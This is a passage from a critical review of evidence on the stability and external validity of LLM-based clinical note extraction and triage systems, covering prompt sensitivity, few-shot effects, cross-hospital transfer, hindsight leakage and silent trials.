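Rewording the instruction can change a model's answers even when the task stays the same. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) compares three prompts for extracting the same information from discharge summaries. One describes the task in prose, one tells the model to quote the relevant passages first, and one is a questionnaire. Murin tested all three on the same 1,500 summaries with two OpenAI models from March 2026, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4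 nano. The temperature was set to zero, so random sampling shouldn't explain the differences. The prompts were zero-shot, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of examples.

For 17 items, such as whether the patient had a palliative care consultation, the models had to answer "yes", "no" or "not documented". The median agreement between prompts, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger.

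Many of the disagreements were fairly harmless. The smaller model processed a larger sample of 6,500 summaries, where 69% of the disagreements were between "no" and "not documented" and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". The other 29%, between "yes" and "not documented", are more worrying. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the median kappa rose to 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger. A team that only wants a list of patients can also merge the two answers, because neither puts anyone on the list.

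The models also had to choose each patient's main reason for admission from 47 categories. Here the choice of model mattered more than the wording:

| What changed | Summaries given a different main reason |
|---|---|
| The prompt, with the larger model | 11–12% |
| The prompt, with the smaller model | 26–32% |
| The model, with the same prompt | 46–48% |

Murin concludes that the model matters several times more than the wording, but this compares the change of model with only the first row (about one summary in eight). Changing the model matters only about 1.6 times as much as the change in the second row.

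Some of the changes also made the labels more specific. The smaller model put 44% of its labels in vague categories such as "other", while the larger one put 26% there. A patient who moves from "other" to "planned operation" has a different label, but the two labels don't really conflict. Even so, a hospital that counts admissions by reason would see its figures jump on the day it changed models. Murin recommends fixing the model version and repeating the comparison before any replacement. The two models differ a lot in size, so replacing one with a newer version of similar size might change fewer labels, but the experiment didn't test that.

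Murin then used the smaller model with the prose prompt on all 331,793 admissions in the collection. If the sample is representative, using either of the other two prompts would have changed the main reason assigned to 86,000 to 100,000 of those admissions.

### More examples and more missed patients

Changing the number of examples can help one model and hurt another. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested six models on 300 messages from patients to an online medical service. The models sorted each message into self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. They did this with no examples, with one example per category and with three per category. The macro-F1 scores were:

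| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.370 |
| Average | 0.351 | 0.356 | 0.406 |

All six models scored higher with 12 examples than with none, but four of them scored lower with four examples than with none. These drops are small, and some may be due to chance, because with 300 messages most scores have a margin of error of about ±0.05. A hospital that tried four examples with Llama and saw its score drop might reasonably have stopped there and missed the larger gain from 12.

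The experiment varied only the number of examples. The 12-example prompt contains the same four examples as the shorter one plus eight more, and the researchers picked clear cases for both. They didn't try other examples or another order, so the table can't show whether the gain came from having more examples or from those specific eight. One of the eight describes a niece who has turned pale and stopped responding four times, with shallow breathing. Its label is "schedule-visit", presumably because her scans were normal and she had recovered. A model that learns from this example learns a judgement that some doctors would disagree with.

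Macro-F1 also treats the two directions of error alike, although missing an urgent patient is usually worse than a false alarm. Take 100 invented messages, of which 20 are urgent, and two prompts:

| | Prompt X | Prompt Y |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, marked urgent | 19 | 14 |
| Urgent, marked routine | 1 | 6 |
| Routine, marked urgent | 36 | 6 |
| Routine, marked routine | 44 | 74 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

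Anyone choosing between the prompts by macro-F1 would pick Y, which scores much better because it raises 30 fewer false alarms. But Y misses six urgent patients instead of one.

In the triage study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best macro-F1, 0.475, and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest of the four leading models, 0.404. But of the 63 patients who needed urgent or emergency care, Claude Haiku missed eight and GPT-4o-mini missed one. GPT-4o-mini also had the lowest overall rate of under-triage (rating a patient as less urgent than they are), at 5.3%, though it got 20 fewer of the 300 messages right than Claude Haiku did. The study's safety table covers only the best-scoring prompt for each leading model, so it doesn't show whether adding examples made any one model miss more patients.

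None of the four leading models rated an emergency two or more levels too low. The study reports a 95% bootstrap interval of 0% to 0% for this error rate, but the bootstrap usually understates uncertainty when a small sample contains no errors. With 26 emergencies, the Wilson interval is 0% to about 13%.

### Rewording the patient's story

Clinicians describe the same patient in different words, and a model should give the same answer whichever words they use. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took 200 multiple-choice questions, half from MedQA and half from a similar set called DiagnosisQA. They had a language model rewrite each question in ten ways, such as by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Software and a clinician then removed any version that changed the medical meaning, which left 1,761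 of the 2,000.

Researchers gave reworded medical questions to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On average, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer, depending on the model and the dataset. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Recasting the question and translating clinical language into lay language tended to affect answers the most, while abbreviations and changes of grammatical voice had less effect. Models trained on medical text were no more consistent overall than general ones.

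These percentages come from small models answering exam-style questions, so they may not apply to a large model reading hospital notes. But leading models also changed their answers after trivial edits in *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a stress test mainly about medical images.

Alkaeed and colleagues ran their main tests on compressed models, which need less memory, and repeated some tests without compression. Compression made little difference for most models, but Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 7% of DiagnosisQA rewordings when compressed and 3% when not. A hospital that compresses a model to fit its own computers should therefore test the compressed version, even if it has already tested the original.

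### Choosing a prompt for stability

If wording matters this much, a hospital could look for a prompt that still works when reworded. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*. Their company, Century Health, runs a system that extracts data from patient records, and they note that vendors and local teams keep adjusting the prompts in such systems.

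The method starts with a prompt and has a language model write several paraphrases of it. It measures the prompt's accuracy and its flip rate, the share of cases in which a paraphrase changes the answer. A language model then sees the wrong answers and the unstable cases and proposes new prompts. The method keeps the best one if it improves on

J = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

and repeats the process until it stops finding improvements. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried this on two kinds of task. In one, models judged requests and answers about patients' records, and in the other, they identified the type of multiple sclerosis from neurology notes. Including the flip rate in the score produced steadier prompts than optimising for accuracy alone, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy. The loop scores its candidates on an evaluation set of at most 200 cases, so some of the improvement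 may be a winner's curse.

There is also a trap in the formula when a condition is rare. Suppose that one note in ten mentions advanced cancer, and that a hospital is comparing three invented prompts:

| | Accuracy | Flip rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.420 |
| Prompt B | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.445 |
| A prompt that always produces "no" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.450 |

The useless prompt ranks first because its answer never changes. Using F1 instead of accuracy would fix this, since a prompt that never finds a patient has an F1 of zero. With that change, the approach seems sensible, particularly for a hospital whose staff will keep editing the prompt.

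### Whether stronger models are steadier

The evidence on whether stronger models are steadier is mixed. In Murin's experiment the larger model was clearly steadier across prompts on the main reason for admission and on the merged yes-or-no items. It was no steadier on the three-way items, and on some it was much worse. For acute kidney injury, the larger model's kappa was 40 points below the smaller model's with three possible answers, but 6 points above it once "no" and "not documented" were merged. So its prompts must have disagreed mostly about "no" and "not documented". (Murin's paper at one point blames the smaller model for disagreements of this kind, which doesn't fit its own numbers.)

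Alkaeed and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's steadiness under rewording and its size or accuracy. On MedQA, the most accurate of the 16 models got 72% of the questions right, but rewording could change whether it was right on 37% of them, the highest share of any model. The share was lowest, at 15%, for a model with 1.5 billion weights that got only 29% right. That model looked steady partly because it got many questions wrong however they were worded. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that higher accuracy didn't guarantee steadiness.

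Reviews of earlier work also differ on how robust larger models are. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, cites a study of general language models as evidence that larger models are comparatively robust, while Kolbeinsson and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that they are not uniformly robust. Both could be right if larger models are more robust on average, with many exceptions.

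From Murin's results, I think a larger model helps when the question has a clear answer in the note, but helps much less when the categories are vague.

If so, a hospital may gain more from rewriting an ambiguous question than from buying a bigger model. The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may well give more consistent results.

The studies also differ on whether a model's confidence can reveal unstable answers. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, favoured one answer more clearly in cases where paraphrasing didn't change its answer than in cases where it did. Alkaeed and colleagues found only a weak link between confidence and stability, but they compared averages for whole models. Low confidence might therefore help staff find the notes on which a system's answers are unstable, even if it is little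 use for choosing between systems.

### Stable answers that are wrong

All of these experiments measure how much results change when the model, prompt or examples change. Large changes are a good reason to distrust a score published for a different combination of the three. But stable results aren't evidence of accuracy, which Murin's study couldn't measure because it had no human labels.

In the triage study, two models could agree and still be wrong. The researchers paired the leading models and checked the messages on which both gave the same answer. When both chose self-care, they were right 91% to 98% of the time, but when both chose review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only 24% to 27% of the time. A hospital that accepted every answer on which two models agreed would be fairly safe with the self-care answers but wrong about most of the 24-to-48-hour ones.

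A changed answer does not necessarily harm anyone. If the answer changes from "no" to "not documented", the palliative care team's list stays the same. If it changes from "yes" to "not documented", a patient drops off the list, and whether that patient loses out depends on whether a nurse or doctor would have noticed them anyway. None of these experiments tracked whether changed answers affected patients.

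A hospital can still use the disagreements. The two prompts at the start of this section flagged 100 notes each and shared 70, so a doctor could read the 60 notes that only one of them flagged in about two hours, at two minutes a note. This would show which prompt is better on those notes and identify some patients whom one prompt missed. To look for patients whom both missed, the doctor would also need to read a sample of the notes that neither prompt flagged.

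## Tests at other hospitals, in other years and earlier in care

The experiments in the last section changed the prompt or the model but kept the notes the same. External validation tests the finished system on notes from another place or period. Systems usually do worse on these notes, with losses ranging from a few points of F1 to almost complete failure.

### What changes between hospitals

Li and Groth (2024), in *How different is different?*, distinguish two changes that affect named entity recognition, one in the text (input shift) and one in the categories (label shift). They measured both across 12 datasets, one of them clinical. A model trained on a broad mix of news, web pages and phone conversations lost 63 points of F1 on emails, although the two datasets shared labels. Neither dataset is medical, so this result shows only how severe an input shift can be.

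Report templates can differ between hospitals, which is one source of input shift (a change in the text a model receives). In *Who labels best?*, language models matched or beat hand-written rules at extracting facts from CT reports on pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). But all the reports came from one hospital network and followed one template, and the paper warns that performance may differ on free text or other templates.

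Labelling rules differ too, even between neighbouring hospitals. *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* (Kraljevic, Searle and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for finding medical concepts in notes and its use at three London hospital trusts. King's College Hospital classed each mention as affirmed, negated or hypothetical. University College London Hospitals had a yes-or-no label for negation and a separate one for whether a problem was confirmed or suspected. South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, used the labels "patient", "other" and "NA". A model that learned one of these schemes would score lower under another, even if it interpreted every sentence correctly.

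Hospitals also differ in case mix, meaning which patients they see. If a system works better for some groups than for others, its average score will change with the mix. *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* reports an F1 of 0.82 for Hispanic patients and 0.64 for non-Hispanic patients, with a p-value of 0.02. But the study made nine such comparisons. If they were independent, there would be about a 17% chance of at least one p-value that low even if the system worked equally well for all groups.

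In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a model with 70 billion parameters had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women. A much smaller model had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Several groups contained very few patients, so the study can't establish whether the models perform equally well across groups.

### The same ranking, a different threshold

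Han, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *RADS*, report a much worse failure. They fine-tuned ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to hospital notes, to recognise invasive fungal infection in reports describing cells and tissue under a microscope. On new reports of the same kind, the model found seven of eight infections. On PET-CT reports, it found four of 31, a recall of 0.13, with a precision of 1.00.

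The test had only 42 scan reports, but that is enough to show that recall fell sharply, since its 95% Wilson interval runs from 5% to 29%. However, the type of report changed, and the paper doesn't show that the hospital changed as well. I expect a smaller loss between two hospitals that write the same kind of report.

Part of the explanation is probably that the infection was present in 14% of the microscope reports and 69% of the scan reports. A model trained on mostly negative reports tends to give low scores, so few scan reports reached the cut-off. When Han and colleagues instead trained a model on scan reports and tested it on microscope reports, it flagged all 52, of which eight were positive.

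Such a model can still rank reports well. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive report scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three infected patients' reports score 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and two uninfected patients' reports score 0.10 and 0.05. The AUC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 misses all three infections. A cut-off of 0.15 would find all three with no false alarms.

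Something close to this happened when Han and colleagues added five labelled scan reports to the training data. They compared several ways of choosing the five, including their own method, RADS:

| How the five reports were chosen | AUC | Infections found (of 31) | False alarms (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the model was least sure of | 0.830 | 12 | 1 |
| RADS | 0.833 | 27 | 4 |

The 31 positive and 11 negative reports form 341 pairs to rank. The two models' AUCs differ by only one pair, but one model found more than twice as many infections as the other.

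If only the prevalence changes, we can work out how far the cut-off should move. Bayes' theorem gives

new odds = old odds × [p₂/(1 − p₂)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)]

where p₁ is the prevalence in the old place and p₂ the prevalence in the new one. Going from 14% to 69% multiplies the odds by about 13.7. A report that the old model scores at 0.07 now has an even chance of being positive, so the cut-off should fall from 0.50 to 0.07. Every report's odds are multiplied by the same number, so their order, and therefore the AUC, stays the same.

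In this case the vocabulary changed too, so the formula can't be the full explanation. Han and colleagues give no AUC for the model before it was given any scan reports, so it's impossible to tell how much of its ranking ability it kept after the move.

A hospital can reset a cut-off with a modest number of labels. A doctor reads local notes in the order they come until *n* of them are positive, and the team sets the cut-off at the lowest score among those *n*. A new positive note will then reach the cut-off with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), on average. Five positive notes give an expected recall of 83%, and 20 give 95%. At a prevalence of one in ten, finding 20 means reading about 200 notes. If the system ranks notes poorly, it could still produce too many false alarms to be usable. The method also only works for systems that produce a score. With a yes-or-no prompt, the team would have to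 change the wording instead.

With five labels for adaptation, RADS raised the F1 on scan reports from 0.23 to 0.87. That is only 0.02 above the 0.85 that flagging every report would give, because 31 of the 42 test reports were positive. One of the rival methods did flag every report. A model trained on American chest X-ray reports to find pneumonia, a different disease, scored 0.84 on the same test without any adaptation, because it flagged 38 of the 42 reports.

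The five reports that RADS selected were also all or nearly all positive. When Han and colleagues drew five reports at random with different proportions of positives and negatives, the best results came from using five positives. Much of the gain may therefore come from simply showing the model more infections, which would raise its scores. That is still useful to a hospital, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to read a new kind of report from five examples.

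### From American notes to Pakistani ones

Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, tested a change of country. Six clinical experts labelled 200 notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. The researchers then trained four medical language models twice, once on public American notes and once on the Pakistani ones, and tested each version on both. Testing on the same source is called internal validation. These are the F1 scores for marking medical problems, tests and treatments:

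| Model | Trained US, tested US | Trained US, tested Pakistan | Trained Pakistan, tested Pakistan | Trained Pakistan, tested US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The American-trained models lost 15 to 26 points in Pakistan. Training on Pakistani notes instead recovered 70% to 80% of that loss. This took only 120 notes, but each contained about 700 labelled words or parts of words. That is much less work than building a language model, but a lot more than writing five examples.

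Hasheminasab and colleagues attribute the drop to bias in models built mostly on data from rich countries. Bias may contribute, but the models trained in Pakistan lost even more (19 to 36 points) on American notes. The pattern looks to me more like a general mismatch between the two datasets, some of which could come from differences in the annotators' rules for where a phrase starts and stops. The Pakistani clinicians could check this by relabelling a few dozen American notes.

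The results for GPT-3.5, the general-purpose model, were different. Without any fine-tuning, it scored 0.77 on the American notes and 0.91 on the Pakistani ones. The rise may be real, but the 0.91 isn't comparable with the 0.58 to 0.71 in the table, because the researchers seem to have scored GPT-3.5 in another way. Its recall equals its accuracy in every test, which happens when recall is averaged over categories in proportion to their size. The other four models' accuracy is well above their recall in almost every test. The scores are therefore not enough to conclude that general models work well on notes from other hospitals and specialised ones don't.

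Scores also fell by 16 to 19 points on a second task, which had nine categories of drug information. Those figures may be unreliable. The results for GatorTron and ClinicalBERT on Pakistani notes are identical to four decimal places, including the confidence intervals, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

The models did even worse at answering questions about the notes. GatorTron's BLEU score, which measures word overlap much as ROUGE does, fell from 0.91 to 0.46. But overlap scores fall when the writing style changes, even if the meaning stays the same. In *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (2026), moving a model that writes reports on brain recordings to another site lowered its word overlap from 0.56 to 0.36, but lowered a score based on similarity of meaning only from 0.87 to 0.80. Some of the drop in the Pakistani test could likewise come from differences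 in phrasing.

### Three London trusts

By contrast, the gap was small for MedCAT, which looks up terms in a medical dictionary and uses the surrounding words to decide between possible meanings. Kraljevic and colleagues trained it on 17 million unlabelled documents at King's College Hospital, then on clinicians' annotations. Its average F1 over 14 groups of conditions and symptoms was 0.947.

| Trust | F1 on arrival | After learning from unlabelled local notes | After adding local annotations | Local annotations |
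|---|---|---|---|---|
| University College London Hospitals | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.926 | 499 |
| South London and Maudsley | 0.885 | 0.907 | 0.945 | 1,425 |

The initial losses were 0.044 and 0.062. At University College London Hospitals, 499 annotations recovered about half of the loss. At South London and Maudsley, 1,425 annotations recovered nearly all of it, even though a mental health trust's notes are very different from a general hospital's. Each annotation is a single marked term, so making 499 of them takes far less work than fully labelling 120 notes.

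This is decent evidence that moving a system can take little work, but it is close to a best case because all three trusts are in the same city and used the same national dictionary of terms. The standard deviation between conditions also rose from 0.044 at King's to 0.103 at University College London Hospitals, so some conditions must have lost much more than the four-point average. At South London and Maudsley, the researchers discarded the annotations on which their two annotators disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases and raised the score.

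Kraljevic and colleagues also tested whether labels from one hospital help a model at another. A model trained on labels from King's and then on labels from South London and Maudsley had a macro-F1 about 0.08 higher at deciding whether a mention was affirmed than one trained only on South London and Maudsley's labels. So a hospital with few labels of its own should usually start from another hospital's model if it can get one.

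### Larger models and other languages

Newer language models seem to lose less performance than BERT models when tested on notes from new sources. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compared the two at extracting information from notes. The newer models' F1 was only about 4% higher when the training and test notes came from the same sources, but about 16% higher on an outside dataset.

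Models can also perform well in a language other than English. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best open models correctly answered about 95% of 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients having breast cancer screening or treatment. The study had no matching English test, so it doesn't measure how the change of language affected accuracy.

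Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, pooled intensive care data from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. Translating the Dutch and German words into English worked better than using a multilingual model. But their text consisted of measurements and prescriptions written out as words, and doctors' prose is harder to translate word by word.

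A second hospital can also adapt a prompted model by rewriting its prompt. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) added one institution's own rules to a prompt for removing personal details. The main test used 100 notes from that institution, and nobody has yet established whether the added rules help elsewhere.

External validation is harder to interpret when the second hospital rewrites the prompt. If it replaces the five examples with its own, it is testing a new system built by the same method. The result shows how well the method works at another hospital, which a third hospital would want to know before writing its own examples, but not how well the original prompt would work if a vendor installed it unchanged.

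### Notes written later

A system's performance can also drop over time at the same hospital, as new templates are introduced, treatments change and different departments start sending patients. For general text, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that language models predict text from years close to their training data better than text from distant years. The drop is larger for later years than for earlier ones, and hospitals always use a model on text written after its training data.

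*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of a system on clinical notes written after it was built. The system looks for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the liver or lungs. On 263 existing notes held back for testing, it detected current side effects with an F1 of 0.92. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, its F1 was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

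The two scores are slightly different measures. The later one pools labels for whether the side effect was present, whether the doctor attributed it to the immunotherapy, and whether the doctor stated how certain that was. But the system had scored between 0.91 and 0.94 on all three in the older notes, so pooling them can't explain a drop this large. The earlier score also gives half its weight to notes without the side effect, which are usually easier, and no such average appears in the definition of the later score. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in documentation and case mix. A change in prevalence alone would also move F1, so the system's accuracy may have fallen less than the scores suggest.

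Change over time can also affect the threshold more than the ranking. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviews ten studies and warns that a model's probabilities can become less accurate even while its ranking looks stable. None of the ten studies trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones, although researchers could do this with data they already have.

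*Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information* tested its models in child psychiatry on data from a later period and found that the mix of referring departments had changed substantially. It suggests recalibrating the intercept as a possible remedy. Like the prevalence correction above, this multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so it can correct a decision threshold but can't improve how the models rank patients.

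### Notes that already contain the conclusion

One of the five labelled sentences at the start read "Pancreatic ca, liver mets on CT, palliative consult placed". A system could learn from it that "palliative consult" indicates advanced cancer. That rule would work very well on completed records but would be nearly useless to a palliative care team, which already knows about the patients it has been asked to see.

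Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish two problems. The first is leakage, where a test includes information that didn't exist at the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code. Researchers can prevent this by checking timestamps. The second is information like the consult order, which passes any leakage check because it was already in the record when the system read it. But the order exists only because a clinician had already recognised the patient's problem, so someone who wants help before that point can't rely on it.

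Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version of its sepsis warning system. An external test on 38,455 hospital stays found an AUC of 0.63. Another study measured 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

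Leaving out those predictions also changes which patients are in the test, so Yang and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to doctors' judgement. The problem is not inevitable, since an updated version of the system scored almost the same when researchers applied a similar restriction (0.80–0.90, compared with 0.82–0.92 before). These systems mostly use measurements and orders, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is for notes.

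Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured it with text. They took 1,053 emergency admissions and asked four language models to choose each patient's diagnosis from 50 groups. The models saw one of three descriptions of the same patient:

| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Information from arrival: main complaint, vital signs, urgency and medical history | 25.4% |
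| A benchmark-style summary written from the completed record | 39.7% |
| The history section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Removing diagnosis names from all three barely changed the gaps. Other words still revealed the answer, such as "melena" (black, bloody stools) for bleeding in the gut. Rewriting the arrival information as a narrative added only 1.5 points, so writing style doesn't explain the difference either. The gap appeared again, slightly smaller, in 1,091 other patients.

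Zhu and colleagues call these gaps an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Their data contain no notes from the doctor who first saw the patient, and that doctor may well have heard about the black stools. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion weights. Still, a system that scores 45% on discharge summaries could plausibly score much lower in the emergency department. The ranking of six interactive systems barely changed between descriptions, so a test on completed records may be more useful for choosing a system than for predicting how well it will work.

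Filtering notes by date only partly prevents them from revealing the outcome a model is meant to predict. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) describes models that predict whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery, using only notes from before the discharge decision. But *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that staff may write about discharge plans before the formal discharge. A note that mentions arranging transport home can pass the date filter and still reveal the outcome.

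For the palliative care team, a better test would use each patient's notes as they stood on a particular morning and count separately the patients nobody had referred yet. In an invented example, 100 patients have advanced cancer and 60 already have a referral in their notes. A system finds 57 of those 60, but only 20 of the other 40. Its overall recall is 77%, but its recall among the patients the team doesn't know about is 50%. If the hospital only wanted to count last year's cases of advanced cancer, 77% would be the right figure, because the system would be reading completed notes.

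## Observation of systems in use

A hospital can test a system on live notes, while staff are still writing them, instead of on completed records. It can hide the output, or let staff use it and observe the results. Of the five main systems below, only the one that extracts sepsis quality measures had a few worked examples in its prompt. Two had prompts with no examples, and developers trained the other two on far more data than a few-shot system gets. Most of this evidence therefore applies only indirectly to few-shot systems, although a nurse who ignores alerts will probably ignore them whatever method produced them.

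### Silent trials

A silent trial, in which staff can't see the system's output, tests what a benchmark doesn't, such as the software that fetches the notes and how the system handles half-written notes and the patients who arrive that month.

*Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a silent trial by Kwong and colleagues in which a model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, which is chance level. After the team fixed the problems, the AUC was 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent datasets. Like this model, which didn't read clinical notes, a few-shot system depends on live data feeds.

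*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial in which a language model read notes at two emergency departments in San Diego. An older system called COMPOSER scores each patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) every hour, mostly from vital signs and laboratory tests. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model checks the notes for about 50 signs and symptoms, and a calculator uses its answers to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it. This triggers an alert if sepsis ranks in the top five and the model found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

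The prompt contains no worked examples, but the team tuned the calculator on labelled patients from September 2023, so the whole system needed many labels.

| | Stored records, October–December 2023 | Silent trial, May–June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Precision | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| F1 | 61.0% | 63.9% |

The scores held up, unlike those in Gallifant and colleagues' silent trial. But only 139 of the 754 patients in the San Diego trial had sepsis, so the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 63% to 78%, and the trial could have missed a moderate drop. Sepsis was also slightly more common than in the stored records, which would explain about half of the rise in precision.

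I trust the comparison between the two periods more than the scores themselves. Shashikumar and colleagues counted an alert as correct if the patient had sepsis and it was anywhere in the top five, but as a false alarm only if the patient didn't have sepsis and it ranked first. So if sepsis ranked third for a patient who didn't have it, the alert seems not to have counted, although a nurse would still have had to deal with it. This rule makes precision look better in both periods. The study also left out patients whose COMPOSER score never passed 0.5, so any cases of sepsis among them don't lower the sensitivity.

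Silent trials have their own bias when the reference label depends on what staff did. In San Diego, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics. If doctors overlooked an infection that the system caught, the correct alert would count as a false alarm. Two clinicians on the study team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Those alerts might have been useful, but a suspected infection isn't sepsis, so the review doesn't show that the true precision was higher.

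*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines exist for running silent trials. Because staff never see the system's output, even a perfect silent trial can't show whether they would act on it.

### Sepsis measures at UC San Diego

American hospitals must report whether their sepsis care met a government standard called SEP-1. Working this out for one patient takes 63 steps and a lot of reading. In *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024) used a small language model, with a few worked examples in its prompts, to sort each case into "pass", "fail" or "outside the measure".

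*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) describes the live use of a later version during a randomised trial of faster feedback to doctors. It refers to the earlier prompts, so this version was presumably few-shot too.

| | Development | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SOLAR 10.7B | Llama 3.1 8B, majority vote of three runs |
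| Cases | 100, from early 2022 | 301, from December 2024 to July 2025 |
| Compared with | The answers the hospital had reported | Three expert reviewers |
| Cases outside the measure | About 60 | Excluded |
| Agreement | 90% | 92% |

The model, the cases and the reviewers all changed, and the team kept improving the system during the trial, so this doesn't show that the same system performed slightly better in practice.

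Chance agreement was also more likely in the live cases. Doctors met the standard in 227 of the 292 cases with a reported result, so a system that always answered "pass" would have agreed with the reviewers 78% of the time. In development, always answering "outside the measure" would have been right about 62% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82 in development. If the live system passed about as many cases as the reviewers did, its kappa was around 0.77. The difference is too small to show that performance declined, and the results don't show that it improved.

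The live reviewers checked each case "for agreement with the system", so they probably saw its answer first, which could have nudged them towards agreeing. They checked only cases inside the measure, so they might have missed any patients the system had wrongly put outside it.

During development, a doctor reviewed the ten disagreements and sided with the system in four. The doctor also rechecked a random tenth of the 90 agreements, about nine cases, and found no errors. With so few cases, the true rate of shared errors could still be as high as 30%. In one error that would matter to a palliative care team, the system treated palliative radiotherapy as "comfort measures only", which means that a patient has stopped all treatment except that aimed at comfort.

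Still, this is the best evidence in this report for a few-shot system in real use. Using a small model and a few examples, the system agreed with experts about 90% of the time on a difficult administrative task. People checked the answers that mattered, and I wouldn't assume the same result without them.

### An opioid screener, before and after

In *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*, Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that reads hospital notes and recommends an addiction specialist for patients who may be misusing opioids. The team trained a neural network on screening questionnaire scores from more than 35,000 hospital stays, so this is not a few-shot system. In earlier validation, the tool had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92%, according to *Clinical Decision Support and Natural Language Processing in Medicine*,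 a literature review.

The preprint *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* (2024) is the source of the figures below. It covers 51,760 stays at the University of Wisconsin's hospital and compares March to October 2023, when the screener was on, with the same months of 2021 and 2022, before the hospital introduced it.

| | Before | After |
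|---|---|---|
| Stays with an addiction consultation | 1.35% | 1.51% |
| Stays with medication for opioid use disorder | 0.76% | 0.71% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, patients with a consultation | 13.7% | 7.9% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, all patients | 13.9% | 14.0% |

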